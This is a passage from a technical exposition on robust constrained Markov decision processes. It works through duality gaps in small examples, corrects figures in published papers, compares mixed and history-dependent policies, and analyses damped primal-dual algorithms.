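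Someone who insists on feasibility would therefore deploy $x = 1$ and earn $16/11 \approx 1.455$. This is $27/110 \approx 0.245$, or 14%, less than the best stationary policy earns, and the loss is nine times the duality gap. The gap measures how far the dual bound is from the primal value, but it does not bound the loss from using a policy that the Lagrangian selects.

With a known kernel, the optimal policy was among the tied maximisers, so a small regularisation term could break the tie in its favour. Here the optimal policy has zero slack, so its Lagrangian value is 1.7 at every multiplier, while the maximum is never below 1.727. A regularisation term would have to raise the optimal policy's value by at least 0.027 relative to one of the two extremes, and a term with a very small weight cannot do that.

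Gradient methods have a related difficulty. At the best multiplier, $27/11$, the Lagrangian falls as $x$ goes from 0 to about 0.446, then rises until $x = 1$. The optimal policy, at $x = 0.471$, has a Lagrangian value less than 0.0001 above the lowest of any stationary policy. Gradient ascent that starts there with the multiplier fixed moves away and ends at $x = 1$. If the multiplier also adjusts, dual descent can alternate between the two extremes as it did with a known kernel, but now no stationary policy reproduces the average of their robust values.

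### The published figure

Ma and colleagues use the same discount factor and the same range of $q$, but set the threshold to 1, and they report a gap of $21/22$. This cannot be right. The constraint value of a stationary policy never exceeds $2/9$ in the worst case, so a threshold of 1 makes the problem infeasible. (Even with the most favourable $q$ in the range, always taking $a_1$ gives only $6/11$.)

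At a threshold of 1, the paper's formula for the best policy gives $x = 8$, which is not a probability. Its formula for the primal value then gives $1/2$, and its formula for the dual value gives $2 - 27/11 = -5/11$. The difference is $21/22$, the reported gap.

These values are incorrect, because the primal and dual values are both minus infinity. The primal value is minus infinity by the usual convention, since no policy is feasible. The dual value is minus infinity because every policy misses the threshold by at least $7/9$, so every policy's Lagrangian decreases without bound as the multiplier grows. The formula for the dual value assumes that $D(\lambda)$ reaches its minimum at $\lambda = 27/11$. That is true only if $D(\lambda)$ stops falling there, but it keeps falling for thresholds above $2/9$.

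The reported gap also has the wrong sign. Ma and colleagues subtract the dual value from the primal value, so by weak duality the result cannot be positive, yet they report a positive number. This happens because the line $2 - 27u/11$ lies above the curve $(2-u)/(1+u)$ between the ends of the frontier, but below it past $u = 2/9$, where the curve no longer corresponds to any real policy.

The error is in the choice of threshold, not the construction. At a threshold of $1/9$, the published formulas give a primal value of 1.7 and a dual value of $19/11$, which match the derivation above. The difference is $-3/110$ in the paper's convention, which is consistent with weak duality. The theorem's claim that strong duality can fail therefore still holds, but the gap is about 35 times smaller than the printed one.

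There seems to be no published correction. Ma and colleagues published the paper in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* on 16 May 2025, and the journal record shows no erratum. A preprint they posted on 24 August 2025 still has the threshold of 1 and the figure of $21/22$. In its acknowledgements, they thank Arnob Ghosh and Toshinori Kitamura, who also work on robust constrained MDPs, for comments on OpenReview (a website for public peer review) that helped to correct a technical error in an earlier version. They do not say what the error was, but evidently either it was a different error or they did not carry the correction through to the example.

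This wrong number in an appendix matters more than most because later work relies on the conclusion. *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust CMDP* states as fact that strong duality fails in robust constrained problems and that classical primal-dual approaches therefore do not apply. *Primal-Only Actor Critic Algorithm for Robust Constrained Average Cost MDPs* (2025) also treats the failure as known, but credits it to Wang and colleagues and mentions Ma and colleagues only for their algorithm. Wang and colleagues, however, concluded only that strong duality might fail. Showing an actual gap requires an example like this one, with a threshold that some policy can meet.

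### How the gap depends on the threshold

The threshold $1/9$ is special only in that it gives simple fractions. For any threshold $c$ between 0 and $2/9$, the primal value is $(2-c)/(1+c)$ and the dual value is $2 - 27c/11$.

| Threshold | Best $x$ | Primal value | Dual value | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.205 | 1.857 | 1.877 | 0.020 |
| 1/9 | 0.471 | 1.700 | 1.727 | 0.027 |
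| 0.15 | 0.649 | 1.609 | 1.632 | 0.023 |
| 0.2 | 0.889 | 1.500 | 1.509 | 0.009 |
| 2/9 | 1 | 1.455 | 1.455 | 0 |

At a threshold of 0, the policy $x = 0$ is feasible and has the highest objective value, so the constraint does not lower the optimal value. At $2/9$, only $x = 1$ is feasible. The gap is zero at both thresholds because each solution is an endpoint of the frontier, where the line and the curve meet. The gap is positive at every threshold strictly between them. It is largest where the curve has the same slope as the line, at $c = \sqrt{11}/3 - 1 \approx 0.106$. The gap there is about 0.02734, only slightly more than the 0.02727 at $1/9$.

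The best multiplier is $27/11$ for all of these intermediate thresholds, because it is the slope of the same straight line. The sensitivity bound $\lambda^\star\varepsilon$ for known environments no longer holds. Loosening the threshold from 0.05 to 0.04 raises the primal value by 0.0275, which exceeds the bound of 0.0245. This happens because the multiplier describes how the dual value changes, while the primal value follows a different curve.

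### How the gap depends on the uncertainty

The same calculation works for any discount factor strictly between 0 and 1 and any range of $q$ from $\underline q$ to $\overline q$, with $0 < \underline q \le \overline q < 1$. It is convenient to multiply all values by $1-\gamma$, so that they lie between 0 and 1. Let $v$ be the threshold on this scale, let $k = \overline q/\underline q$, and let

$$m = \frac{\gamma \underline q}{1+\gamma \underline q}$$

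be the highest robust constraint value that a policy can reach. The frontier is then

$$\frac{1-v}{1+(k-1)v} = 1 - \frac{k v}{1+(k-1)v},$$

and the straight line between its ends is $1 - kv/(1+(k-1)m)$. Subtracting one from the other and returning to the original scale gives

$$\text{gap} = \frac{k v}{1-\gamma}\left( \frac{1}{1+(k-1)v} - \frac{1}{1+(k-1)m} \right).$$

If $\underline q = \overline q$, then $k = 1$ and the two fractions are equal, so there is no gap, as the theorem for known environments requires. If $k$ exceeds 1 by any amount, the gap is positive at every threshold strictly between 0 and the highest attainable one. An engineer therefore can't remove the gap in this system by measuring the transition probability more precisely, unless the measurement is perfect. But better measurement does make it small:

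| Range of $q$ | Highest attainable constraint value | Threshold with the largest gap | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| exactly 0.5 | 0.400 | none | 0 |
| 0.49 to 0.51 | 0.394 | 0.196 | 0.0008 |
| 0.45 to 0.55 | 0.367 | 0.182 | 0.0043 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.333 | 0.163 | 0.0092 |
| 0.25 to 0.75 | 0.222 | 0.106 | 0.0273 |
| 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.095 | 0.044 | 0.0500 |

These figures are for $\gamma = 0.5$. For narrow ranges around 0.5, the largest gap is roughly 0.08 times the distance from 0.5 to either end of the range, so halving the range's width approximately halves the gap.

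A higher discount factor makes the gap more noticeable. In this example, $\gamma = 0.9$, $q$ ranges from 0.1 to 0.9, and the threshold is $45/109 \approx 0.413$, half the highest attainable constraint value. The best stationary policy has $x \approx 0.478$ and a value of $209/29 \approx 7.207$. The dual value is $1405/181 \approx 7.762$, at a multiplier of about 5.42. The gap is 0.556, or 7.7% of the primal value. As before, maximizing the Lagrangian yields only $x = 0$ and $x = 1$, and the feasible one has a value of about 5.52, 23% less than that of the best stationary policy.

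Part of the increase is a matter of scale, since the largest possible value rises from 2 to 10. Relative to that largest value, the gap in this system has a ceiling. With $\sigma = \sqrt{1+\gamma\underline q}$ and $\tau = \sqrt{1+\gamma\overline q}$, the gap at the worst threshold works out to

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\Big(1 - \frac{1}{\tau^2}\Big)\frac{\tau-\sigma}{\tau+\sigma}.$$

This grows with $\tau$ and shrinks with $\sigma$. Since $\sigma$ is above 1 and $\tau$ is below $\sqrt 2$, the gap is always less than 8.6% of $1/(1-\gamma)$. This bound is specific to this system, which has one uncertain probability and one real decision, and may not hold for larger problems.

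### A larger loss without a gap

The duality gap compares the best policy in a class with the Lagrangian bound for the same class. It can be zero even when the class itself is a poor choice, as a small example from *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust CMDP* shows. Here is a simplified version, without discounting:

- Chance first sends the system to a state $A$, which gives an objective reward of 1, or to a state $B$, which gives a constraint reward of 1. The probability of $A$ can lie anywhere between $\tfrac12 - \delta$ and $\tfrac12 + \delta$.
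- Both states lead to the same final state. There, one action gives an objective reward of 1 and the other gives a constraint reward of 1.
- The threshold on the expected constraint reward is 1.

A policy that remembers where it has been can take whichever final reward it has not yet received. It then collects exactly 1 of each on every run, whatever the probability of $A$ is. (The paper's text has the two final choices the wrong way round, but its totals are those of this policy.)

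A policy that depends only on the final state takes the constraint reward with a fixed probability $y$. In the worst case for the constraint, $B$ has probability $\tfrac12-\delta$, so the robust constraint value is $\tfrac12 - \delta + y$, and $y$ must be at least $\tfrac12+\delta$. In the worst case for the objective, $A$ has probability $\tfrac12-\delta$, so the robust objective value is $\tfrac12 - \delta + 1 - y$, which is at most $1 - 2\delta$. The lack of memory therefore lowers the best robust objective value by $2\delta$, and this loss disappears as the uncertainty shrinks, just as the gap did in the two-state system.

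However, both robust values are linear in $y$ and add up to $2 - 2\delta$. The frontier for policies without memory is therefore a straight line, and their duality gap is zero, even though with $\delta = 0.25$ the best of them earns only half as much as the policy with memory.

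## Can randomising over policies close the gap?

At a threshold of 1/9, the best stationary policy in the two-state system earns 1.7, while the dual value is $19/11 \approx 1.727$. Tossing a fair coin once before the start to choose between $x = 0$ and $x = 1$ can close this gap. Averaged over these two policies, the robust constraint value is 1/9, which meets the threshold, and the robust objective value is 19/11, which equals the dual value.

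Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Strong Duality*, turn this idea into a general method. They prove that strong duality holds in robust constrained problems if Slater's condition is met and the agent may use mixed policies.

### Averaging robust values

Zhang and colleagues mix only deterministic stationary policies, drawing $\pi_i$ with probability $\alpha_i$ from a finite list. They define the robust value of a mixed policy as the average of the robust values of its components:

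$$\widetilde V(\alpha) = \sum_i \alpha_i\, \widetilde V(\pi_i).$$

With this definition, their Proposition 3.1 has a short proof:

1. Take two mixed policies and write both over the same list of components, with zero weight on any component that one of them does not use.
2. Choosing between the two with probabilities $w$ and $1-w$ gives a third mixed policy, whose weights are the averages of theirs. The set of mixed policies is therefore convex.
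3. By definition, the robust objective and constraint values of the third policy are the same averages of the values of the first two.
4. The objective and all constraints are therefore linear in the weights, so the problem is convex and Slater's condition gives a zero gap.

The proof uses no property of the transition kernels, so it works for any list of policies, whatever their values. Mixing makes the attainable set convex. It leaves $D(\lambda)$ unchanged, because an average of Lagrangian values cannot exceed the largest of them. The dual value is therefore unchanged, and the primal value rises to equal it.

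### A game between the policy and the multiplier

Zhang and colleagues find the mixture by playing a repeated game. In each round, the policy player plays a best response, which is a policy that maximises the Lagrangian at the current multiplier. The multiplier player then updates $\lambda$ with a no-regret algorithm, such as gradient descent, whose average loss approaches that of the best fixed multiplier in hindsight.

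After $T$ rounds, let $\hat\pi$ be the mixed policy that draws one of the $T$ policies uniformly, and let $\hat\lambda$ be the average multiplier. The game stops when the highest Lagrangian value at $\hat\lambda$ exceeds the lowest Lagrangian value of $\hat\pi$ by less than a tolerance $\omega$. This must happen eventually, for the following reasons:

1. By the no-regret property, the lowest Lagrangian value of $\hat\pi$ over all multipliers is at least the average of $L(\pi_t, \lambda_t)$ over the rounds, minus an error that vanishes as $T$ grows. This step uses the fact that the Lagrangian of a mixture is the average over its components.
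2. Each $\pi_t$ is a best response, so $L(\pi_t, \lambda_t) \ge L(\pi, \lambda_t)$ for every policy $\pi$.
3. The Lagrangian is linear in the multiplier apart from a constant, so averaging the right-hand side over the rounds gives $L(\pi, \hat\lambda)$. The average of $L(\pi_t, \lambda_t)$ is therefore at least the highest Lagrangian value at $\hat\lambda$.

With gradient descent, the number of rounds grows like $1/\omega^2$. In practice the multipliers also need an upper limit, which the version in the paper's appendix imposes. Without one, any violation would make the lowest Lagrangian value minus infinity.

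In the two-state system, if the multiplier starts at 2.4 and the step size is 0.9, the first best response is $x = 0$. This misses the threshold by 1/9, so the multiplier rises to 2.5. The best response is then $x = 1$, which overshoots by 1/9, and the multiplier returns to 2.4. The best response keeps alternating, but after any even number of rounds $\hat\pi$ is the fair coin and the average multiplier is 2.45. The highest Lagrangian value at that multiplier is 1.7278, and the coin earns 1.7273, so the stopping rule is satisfied for any tolerance above 0.0005.

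### Which policies to mix

Ma and colleagues reply that this result does not apply to their setting. They argue that Zhang and colleagues redefined the problem by changing the policy space, whereas their own example uses the classical definition of a constrained MDP. They also point out that Zhang and colleagues consider only distributions over deterministic policies, not stationary policies that randomise at each step.

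Leaving these out makes no difference in a known environment, because mixtures of deterministic policies attain the same values as all stationary policies. Under robustness the mixtures may do worse, as we can see by changing the rewards in the two-state system. We keep the transitions, the discount factor of 0.5 and the range of $q$ from 0.25 to 0.75. Taking $a_1$ in $s_0$ now earns a constraint reward of 1 and no objective reward, and every other step earns an objective reward of 1 and no constraint reward.

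The constraint value is now the discounted number of times the agent takes $a_1$ in $s_0$, which is $4x/(2+xq)$, and the objective value is 2 minus this number. A larger $q$ lowers the number, so the constraint's worst case is $q = 0.75$ and the objective's worst case is $q = 0.25$:

$$\widetilde V_0(x) = 2 - \frac{16x}{8+x}, \qquad \widetilde V_1(x) = \frac{16x}{8+3x}.$$

With the threshold at $8/11$, half the highest attainable value, the best mixture of the two deterministic policies again chooses each with probability $1/2$, and it earns $10/9 \approx 1.111$. The stationary policy $x = 8/19$ also meets the threshold and earns 1.2.

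This time the frontier is $2 - 8u/(8-u)$, which is strictly concave. Stationary policies have no duality gap, even though the two rewards have different worst kernels. Mixtures of deterministic policies have no gap either, but their primal and dual values are both lower than those of stationary policies.

The remedy is to let the mixture draw from all stationary policies, including randomised ones. The proof of Proposition 3.1 works without changes, and the best mixture is then at least as good as the best stationary policy. But a best response to a multiplier may now have to be randomised.

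### Does the environment see the coin?

Averaging the robust values amounts to assuming that the environment chooses its kernel after the coin has landed, so that each component faces its own worst kernel. If the kernel is an unknown but fixed feature of the world, it cannot depend on the agent's coin. The robust value of the mixture is then the minimum of an average, which is at least as large as the average of the minima:

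$$\min_{P} \sum_i \alpha_i V(\pi_i, P) \;\ge\; \sum_i \alpha_i \min_{P} V(\pi_i, P).$$

The difference can be large. In the earlier system with a good and a bad state, one probability $p$ between 0 and 1 governs both actions in opposite directions. Always taking $a_1$ has a robust value of zero because $p$ may be 0, and so does always taking $a_2$ because $p$ may be 1. The right-hand side is therefore zero for any mixture of the two policies. But if the kernel is chosen before the policy is drawn, choosing between the two with a fair coin earns $1/3$ at $\gamma = 0.5$, whatever $p$ is.

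Duality holds in either case. For a fixed kernel, the value of a mixture is linear in the weights. If the kernel is chosen first, the robust objective and constraint values are minima of these linear functions, so they are concave in the weights instead of linear. Concavity is enough for the proof, with inequalities replacing the equalities in step 3.

In an intermediate case, the environment does not see the coin but can change its kernel during the episode in response to the agent's actions, which can reveal how the coin fell. For each rule for changing the kernel, the value of a mixture is still linear in the weights, so the minimum over rules is again concave and the gap is again zero.

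In the original two-state system, all three assumptions give the same values for the fair coin. The probability $q$ matters only when the agent takes $a_1$, and only the component $x = 1$ takes it, so the environment gains nothing by learning which component it faces.

Even without constraints, it can matter what the environment is allowed to observe. *Bellman Optimality of Average-Reward Robust Markov Decision Processes with a Constant Gain* (2025) studies the long-run average of a single reward. If the paper's optimality equation has a solution, stationary policies do as well as history-dependent ones against an environment that can also react to the history. The case in which the agent has memory but the kernel stays fixed behaves differently, and the paper treats it separately.

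### Replacing the coin with memory

Ma and colleagues also object that a coin toss before the start is not part of the classical problem. However, a policy with memory can achieve the same result without the coin toss. The argument goes back to Harold Kuhn's 1953 theorem on games in which players remember their own moves.

Suppose a mixed policy draws $\pi_i$ with probability $\alpha_i$. An observer who sees the states and actions up to time $t$, but not the draw, can work out how likely each component is:

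$$w_i(h_t) = \frac{\alpha_i \prod_{k<t} \pi_i(a_k \mid s_k)}{\sum_j \alpha_j \prod_{k<t} \pi_j(a_k \mid s_k)},$$

where $h_t$ is the history. The transition probabilities do not appear, because they are the same for every component and cancel. Now define a history-dependent policy that takes action $a$ at time $t$ with probability $\sum_i w_i(h_t)\, \pi_i(a \mid s_t)$.

When we multiply these probabilities along a trajectory, each denominator cancels the numerator of the previous step, leaving $\sum_i \alpha_i \prod_k \pi_i(a_k \mid s_k)$. This is also the probability that the mixed policy chooses those actions. The two policies therefore produce every trajectory with the same probability under every kernel.

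For the fair coin, this construction gives the policy from the end of the section on worst cases, which repeats its first action because that action reveals the component. Unlike the stationary substitute for the coin, $x = 2/(4+q)$, the policy with memory does not depend on the kernel, so it can match the mixture for the objective and the constraint at the same time.

It follows that the gap disappears if we allow all history-dependent policies. Ma and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues do not give this derivation, but it needs only the pieces already in place:

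1. Take two policies with memory, $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$, that are optimal for two different shifts of the thresholds, and a weight $w$.
2. By Kuhn's argument, which also works when the components have memory, some policy $\pi$ has the value $w V_i(\pi_1, P) + (1-w) V_i(\pi_2, P)$ for every reward $i$ and every kernel $P$.
3. Minimising over $P$ gives $\widetilde V_i(\pi) \ge w \widetilde V_i(\pi_1) + (1-w) \widetilde V_i(\pi_2)$.
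4. So $\pi$ meets the averaged thresholds and earns at least the averaged objective value. The perturbation function is therefore concave, and with Slater's condition the gap is zero.

The uncertainty set does not have to be rectangular, or even convex. Write $P_S$ and $D_S$ for the primal and dual values over stationary policies, and $P_H$ and $D_H$ for those over history-dependent policies. Allowing more policies can only raise the dual value, so

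$$P_S \;\le\; D_S \;\le\; D_H = P_H.$$

The best policy with memory therefore achieves a return higher than that of the best stationary policy by at least the stationary duality gap. In a known environment, restricting policies to stationary ones doesn't reduce the best return. Nor does it in a robust problem with a single reward and an $s$-rectangular, convex and closed uncertainty set, as Grand-Clément and colleagues explain. The loss appears when a problem has both constraints and uncertainty.

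This weakens Ma and colleagues' objection. Their theorem is correct for stationary policies, but the classical problem does not restrict policies to be stationary. Grand-Clément, for example, defines the objective of an MDP as a maximum over all history-dependent policies and then proves that stationary ones suffice. For constrained MDPs, too, the sufficiency of stationary policies is a theorem, and it applies to known environments.

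A history-dependent policy can also be strictly better than every feasible stationary one in subprocess-constrained MDPs, which extend the classical model without adding robustness. *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2026) gives an example. Even approximating the best stationary policy is NP-hard in these MDPs, but the paper shows that history-dependent policies avoid both the loss in value and the hardness.

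### What memory adds beyond the coin

The inequality $D_S \le P_H$ can be strict, because memory also lets the agent learn about the kernel. In the two-state system, consider a policy that takes $a_1$ until it first reaches $s_1$ and never takes it again. It reaches $s_1$ at time $t+1$ with probability $(1-q)^t q$, so its constraint value is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t+1} (1-q)^t q = \frac{q}{1+q} \quad \text{for } \gamma = 0.5.$$

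This is $1/5$ at $q = 0.25$ and $3/7$ at $q = 0.75$, compared with $2/9$ and $6/11$ for always taking $a_1$. The new policy has a slightly lower guaranteed constraint value, but it spends much less time in $s_1$ when $q$ is high, which is the worst case for the objective. An agent that follows the new policy with probability $5/9$ and otherwise never takes $a_1$ meets the threshold of $1/9$ exactly.

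| Policy | Robust constraint value | Robust objective value |
|---|---|---|
| Stationary, $x = 8/17$ | 1/9 | 1.700 |
| Fair coin between $x = 0$ and $x = 1$ | 1/9 | 1.727 |
| With probability 5/9, $a_1$ until the first visit to $s_1$; otherwise never $a_1$ | 1/9 | 1.762 |

The last policy earns more than 19/11, the dual value over stationary policies. So that dual value is an upper bound only for stationary policies and mixtures of them. The loss from doing without memory is at least 0.062, more than twice the duality gap of 0.027. (The policy in the table is not the best one with memory either. But under any single kernel the two values add up to 2, so no policy that meets the threshold can earn more than $17/9 \approx 1.889$.)

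The advantage remains even if $q$ can change at every step, because the worst case for this policy is still a constant $q$, equal to 0.25 for the constraint and 0.75 for the objective.

### The price of mixing

A mixed policy meets the constraint only on average over the coin flip. In the two-state system, half of the episodes follow $x = 0$ and earn no constraint reward under any kernel, while the other half earn twice the threshold in the worst case. If the constraint stands for a service that each customer should receive, half of the customers get nothing, and the operator knows which half before their episodes begin.

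Using memory instead of the coin does not help, because each trajectory has the same probability as with the coin. After the first action, the agent is committed to one of the two extremes.

Like the coin, a stationary policy satisfies the constraint only in expectation. At $q = 0.25$, the policy $x = 8/17$ leaves $s_0$ with probability $2/17$ at each visit, so about 53% of its runs fail to leave in the first five attempts. Discounting makes later visits nearly worthless, and these runs earn at most $1/48$. With such heavy discounting, the stationary policy's outcomes are hardly more even across runs than the coin's.

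The difference matters over longer horizons. If the discount factor is close to 1, a run of a stationary policy visits $s_1$ many times, and its total is usually close to the expected value, whereas half of the mixed policy's runs still earn nothing. That is acceptable if the constraint is an average power budget across a large fleet of devices, but not if it is a safety requirement that each device must meet.

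Grand-Clément notes that a history-dependent policy can also be hard to store and deploy, because it may have to keep track of everything that has happened. A mixture of a few stationary policies needs much less memory, since the agent only has to remember which one it drew.

### Why the best response is hard to find

Closing the gap does not make the problem easy to solve. Each round of the game requires a best response, which is a policy that maximises a weighted sum of robust values. Value iteration keeps one number per state and uses the greedy policy, which chooses the action in each state that looks best given these numbers. This method works for robust MDPs with one reward, and for constrained MDPs with a known kernel and a fixed multiplier.

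Zhang and colleagues prove that no method of this form works in general when robustness and constraints are combined. Their Theorem 5.4 concerns operators that update one number per state for a given policy. It states that no such operator can have both of these properties:

- At each state, the update is linear in the policy's action probabilities there, with coefficients that depend only on the current numbers and not on the rest of the policy.
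- The update shrinks differences by a factor of $\gamma$, and its fixed point is the policy's weighted sum of robust values.

The printed proof has a sign error. The constraints are lower bounds, but the Lagrangian subtracts the constraint values, and with the correct sign the proof's example gives no contradiction. Swapping two of the example's constraint rewards repairs it. The repaired example has a start state, a final state and a discount factor of 0.95. From the start state, the system moves to the final state with a probability between 0.9 and 1 and otherwise stays. It never leaves the final state. Policies A and B take the same action in the start state, where each step earns an objective reward of 1 and a constraint reward of 1. In the final state, policy A still earns 1 of each per step, while policy B earns an objective reward of 2 and no constraint reward.

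| Robust values | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Objective, from the final state | 20 | 40 |
| Constraint, from the final state | 20 | 0 |
| Sum, from the final state | 40 | 40 |
| Objective, from the start state | 20 | 38.895 |
| Constraint, from the start state | 20 | 1 |
| Sum, from the start state | 40 | 39.895 |

At a multiplier of 1, the final state has a value of 40 under both policies. But under policy B the two rewards have different worst cases. The worst case for the objective is a delayed move to the final state, where its reward is higher. The worst case for the constraint is an immediate move, because its reward is earned only in the start state. The sum from the start state is therefore 0.105 lower.

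An operator with both properties could not produce this difference. The policies act the same way in the start state, so the operator applies the same update there. The two sets of numbers differ by at most 0.105, so after the update they could differ there by at most $0.95 \times 0.105$. But both sets are fixed points, so the update must leave the difference there at 0.105.

The agent needs to know how the value of the final state divides between the two rewards, which the number 40 does not show. Keeping a separate number for each reward would preserve this information but leave no single quantity to maximise at each state.

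Zhang and colleagues also state a corollary that no operator with the right fixed point "enables" greedy policies. This is incorrect as worded, because a function that ignores the action can satisfy their definition. The definition requires only some function of the numbers and the action whose maximum over actions equals the maximum of the update over policies. The theorem still holds, but it rules out one family of algorithms and does not prove that the problem is computationally hard. Zhang and colleagues themselves suggest that a larger state space might make the problem tractable.

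For general uncertainty sets, their convergence guarantee assumes that an oracle carries out the update and the search for a better policy, each with a bounded error. These errors may add up. If each search for a better policy is off by at most 0.01 and everything else is exact, the guarantee at $\gamma = 0.95$ still allows a final loss of 4.

### The exception: contamination with a fail state

Zhang and colleagues do have an efficient method for contamination sets, the kind of uncertainty in the earlier three-state example. Let $\beta$ be the probability that the environment rather than the known kernel determines the next state. They also assume a fail state, which the system never leaves and where all rewards are zero. Rewards elsewhere are non-negative, so no state can be worth less than the fail state. Sending the system there is therefore the worst the environment can do, for every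 policy and every reward.

The contaminated part of each transition then contributes nothing, and the robust value satisfies

$$\widetilde V(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) \Big( r(s,a) + \gamma(1-\beta) \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, \widetilde V(s') \Big),$$

where $P$ is the known kernel. This is the equation for an ordinary value with the discount factor $\gamma(1-\beta)$. With $\gamma = 0.95$ and $\beta = 0.05$, the new factor is about 0.90, and a reward of 1 at every step is worth about 10 instead of 20. The thresholds still refer to totals under the original discount factor, as Zhang and colleagues point out. Greedy policies work again, because the weighted sum of robust values is the ordinary value of the combined reward.

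But in this case stationary policies already have no gap, because the same kernel is worst for every policy and every reward. Mixing is then only a convenient way to recover a policy from the rounds of the game. Without a fail state, the reduction to a shorter horizon can fail, as in the three-state example, where the lowest-valued state depends on the policy.

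## Algorithms that keep the dual and algorithms that drop it

Mixing policies closes the gap, but the gap remains in the many applications that need a single stationary policy. For these, some algorithms keep the multipliers and look for a stationary point of the Lagrangian, where small changes in the policy or the multipliers bring no first-order improvement. Others drop the multipliers and work on the objective and the constraints directly. The second approach seemed to have stronger guarantees until a 2026 erratum withdrew its best-known guarantee.

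### Gradients of robust values

All of these methods need to know how a robust value changes with the policy. For reward $r_i$ the answer is

$$\frac{\partial \widetilde V_i(\pi)}{\partial \pi(a \mid s)} = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\, d(s)\, Q_i(s,a),$$

where $d(s)$ is the total weight of state $s$ in the visitation distribution, and $Q_i(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ in $s$ and following $\pi$ afterwards. Both come from the kernel that is worst for $r_i$. If only one kernel is worst, this is the exact gradient, even though the worst kernel itself depends on the policy. At a minimum, a small shift of the minimiser has no first-order effect. If several kernels tie, the robust value has a kink, and each of the tied kernels gives its own gradient.

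Wang and colleagues criticise two earlier heuristics that combine robust values with an ordinary policy gradient, because the result need not be the gradient of anything. The two-state system shows what can go wrong. Take $x = 1$, a multiplier of 2.2 and a nominal $q$ of 0.5. The true derivative of the Lagrangian with respect to $x$ is 0.038. If we keep the robust action values but take the visit frequencies from the nominal kernel, we get $-0.045$, which has the wrong sign. With a single reward, the wrong frequencies would only rescale the gradient in each state. With two rewards and two worst kernels, they also change the balance between the rewards. (In this case the wrong direction happens to lead to the better policy, but that is luck.)

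For common rectangular sets the worst case is cheap to compute. Ma and colleagues use sets in which the next-state probabilities may differ from the nominal ones by a vector of length at most $r$. As long as no probability becomes negative, the minimum in the robust recursion is

$$\sum_{s'} P_0(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s') - r\, \lVert V - \bar V \rVert_2,$$

where $P_0$ is the nominal kernel and $\bar V$ is the plain average of $V$ over the states. The first term is an ordinary expectation, so a learner can estimate it from nominal transitions without ever seeing the worst kernel.

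### A damped primal-dual method

The robust primal-dual method of Wang and colleagues alternates two steps. For one constraint with threshold $c$ and a policy with parameters $\theta$, they are

$$\lambda_{t+1} = \Pi_{[0,\Lambda]}\big[\lambda_t - \eta_t\big(\widetilde V_1(\pi_t) - c\big) - \eta_t \tau_t \lambda_t\big],$$

$$\theta_{t+1} = \Pi_{\Theta}\big[\theta_t + \alpha_t\big(\nabla \widetilde V_0(\pi_t) + \lambda_{t+1} \nabla \widetilde V_1(\pi_t)\big)\big].$$

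$\Pi$ is projection onto the allowed set, and $\eta_t$ and $\alpha_t$ are step sizes. The term with $\tau_t$ damps the multiplier, and $\tau_t$ shrinks over time. The upper limit $\Lambda$ is $2/(\zeta(1-\gamma))$, where $\zeta$ is the margin in Slater's condition. This limit is safe even when there is a gap, because the argument that large multipliers give worse bounds does not use strong duality.

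If the gradients of the Lagrangian change smoothly with the policy and the multiplier, the method comes within order $\epsilon$ of a stationary point after order $\epsilon^{-4}$ steps. The resulting policy misses the threshold by at most $2\epsilon$ if the multiplier's next step stays below $\Lambda$, because the cap at $\Lambda$ then doesn't shorten the step, and a small step implies a small violation. If the multiplier is stuck at $\Lambda$, the violation can be larger.

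Wang and colleagues say that strong duality may fail, and their theorem does not use it. Ma and colleagues nonetheless describe this method as assuming strong duality, though they concede that a positive gap does not rule out global convergence of a primal-dual method.

The two-state system with a threshold of $1/9$ bears them out. The policy $x = 1$ gives a margin of $1/9$, so $\Lambda = 36$. We can find the stationary points by elimination:

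- A policy with $x$ below $8/17$ violates the constraint, so the multiplier rises to 36. At that multiplier the Lagrangian increases with $x$, so the policy moves.
- A policy with $x$ above $8/17$ has slack, so the multiplier falls to zero. The Lagrangian then decreases with $x$, and the policy moves again.
- At $x = 8/17$ the slack is zero, and the derivative of the Lagrangian vanishes at $\lambda = 2.43$.

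The only stationary point is therefore the best stationary policy. Both robust values are smooth in $x$, so the convergence theorem applies and the method finds this policy despite the duality gap. The multiplier 2.43 is the slope of the frontier at the threshold, slightly below the best dual multiplier of $27/11 \approx 2.45$.

This may seem odd, because at $\lambda = 2.43$ the policy $x = 8/17$ gives the lowest value of the Lagrangian, not the highest. Without damping, the alternating updates do move away from it, however small the steps. The damping changes this. Suppose the policy moves slowly enough for the multiplier to settle. The first update then gives $\lambda = (c - \widetilde V_1)/\tau$ when the constraint is violated and zero otherwise, so the second update climbs the function

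$$\widetilde V_0(\pi) - \frac{1}{2\tau}\max\big\{0,\; c - \widetilde V_1(\pi)\big\}^2.$$

This is the objective with a quadratic penalty on violations. In the two-state system it has a single peak whenever $\tau$ is below $1/6$. At $\tau = 0.01$ the peak falls short of the threshold by 0.025 and has an objective value of 1.763. At $\tau = 0.001$ the shortfall is 0.0024 and the value is 1.706, and as $\tau$ goes to zero the peak approaches $x = 8/17$. So the method keeps a multiplier, but it behaves like a penalty method for the primal problem.

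Contamination sets need an extra device, because their robust values can have kinks, as at $y = 1/2$ in the three-state example. Wang and colleagues replace the minimum over states with the smooth function

$$\frac{1}{\sigma} \log \sum_{s} e^{\sigma V(s)}, \qquad \sigma < 0.$$

With $n$ states, the smoothed minimum is below the true minimum by at most $\log n / |\sigma|$, which is about 0.011 for three states and $\sigma = -100$. If smoothing changes each robust value by at most $\epsilon$, it changes the dual value by at most $(1+\Lambda)\epsilon$. A version that learns from sampled transitions also takes order $\epsilon^{-4}$ steps, but each step requires value estimates with an error of order $\epsilon^2$. The paper's evaluation method uses order $\epsilon^{-4}$ samples per step to reach that accuracy, for a total of order $\epsilon^{-8}$.

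The theorem does not show that stationary points are good policies. They are in the two-state system, but larger problems can have bad ones.

### Why climbing the Lagrangian can fail

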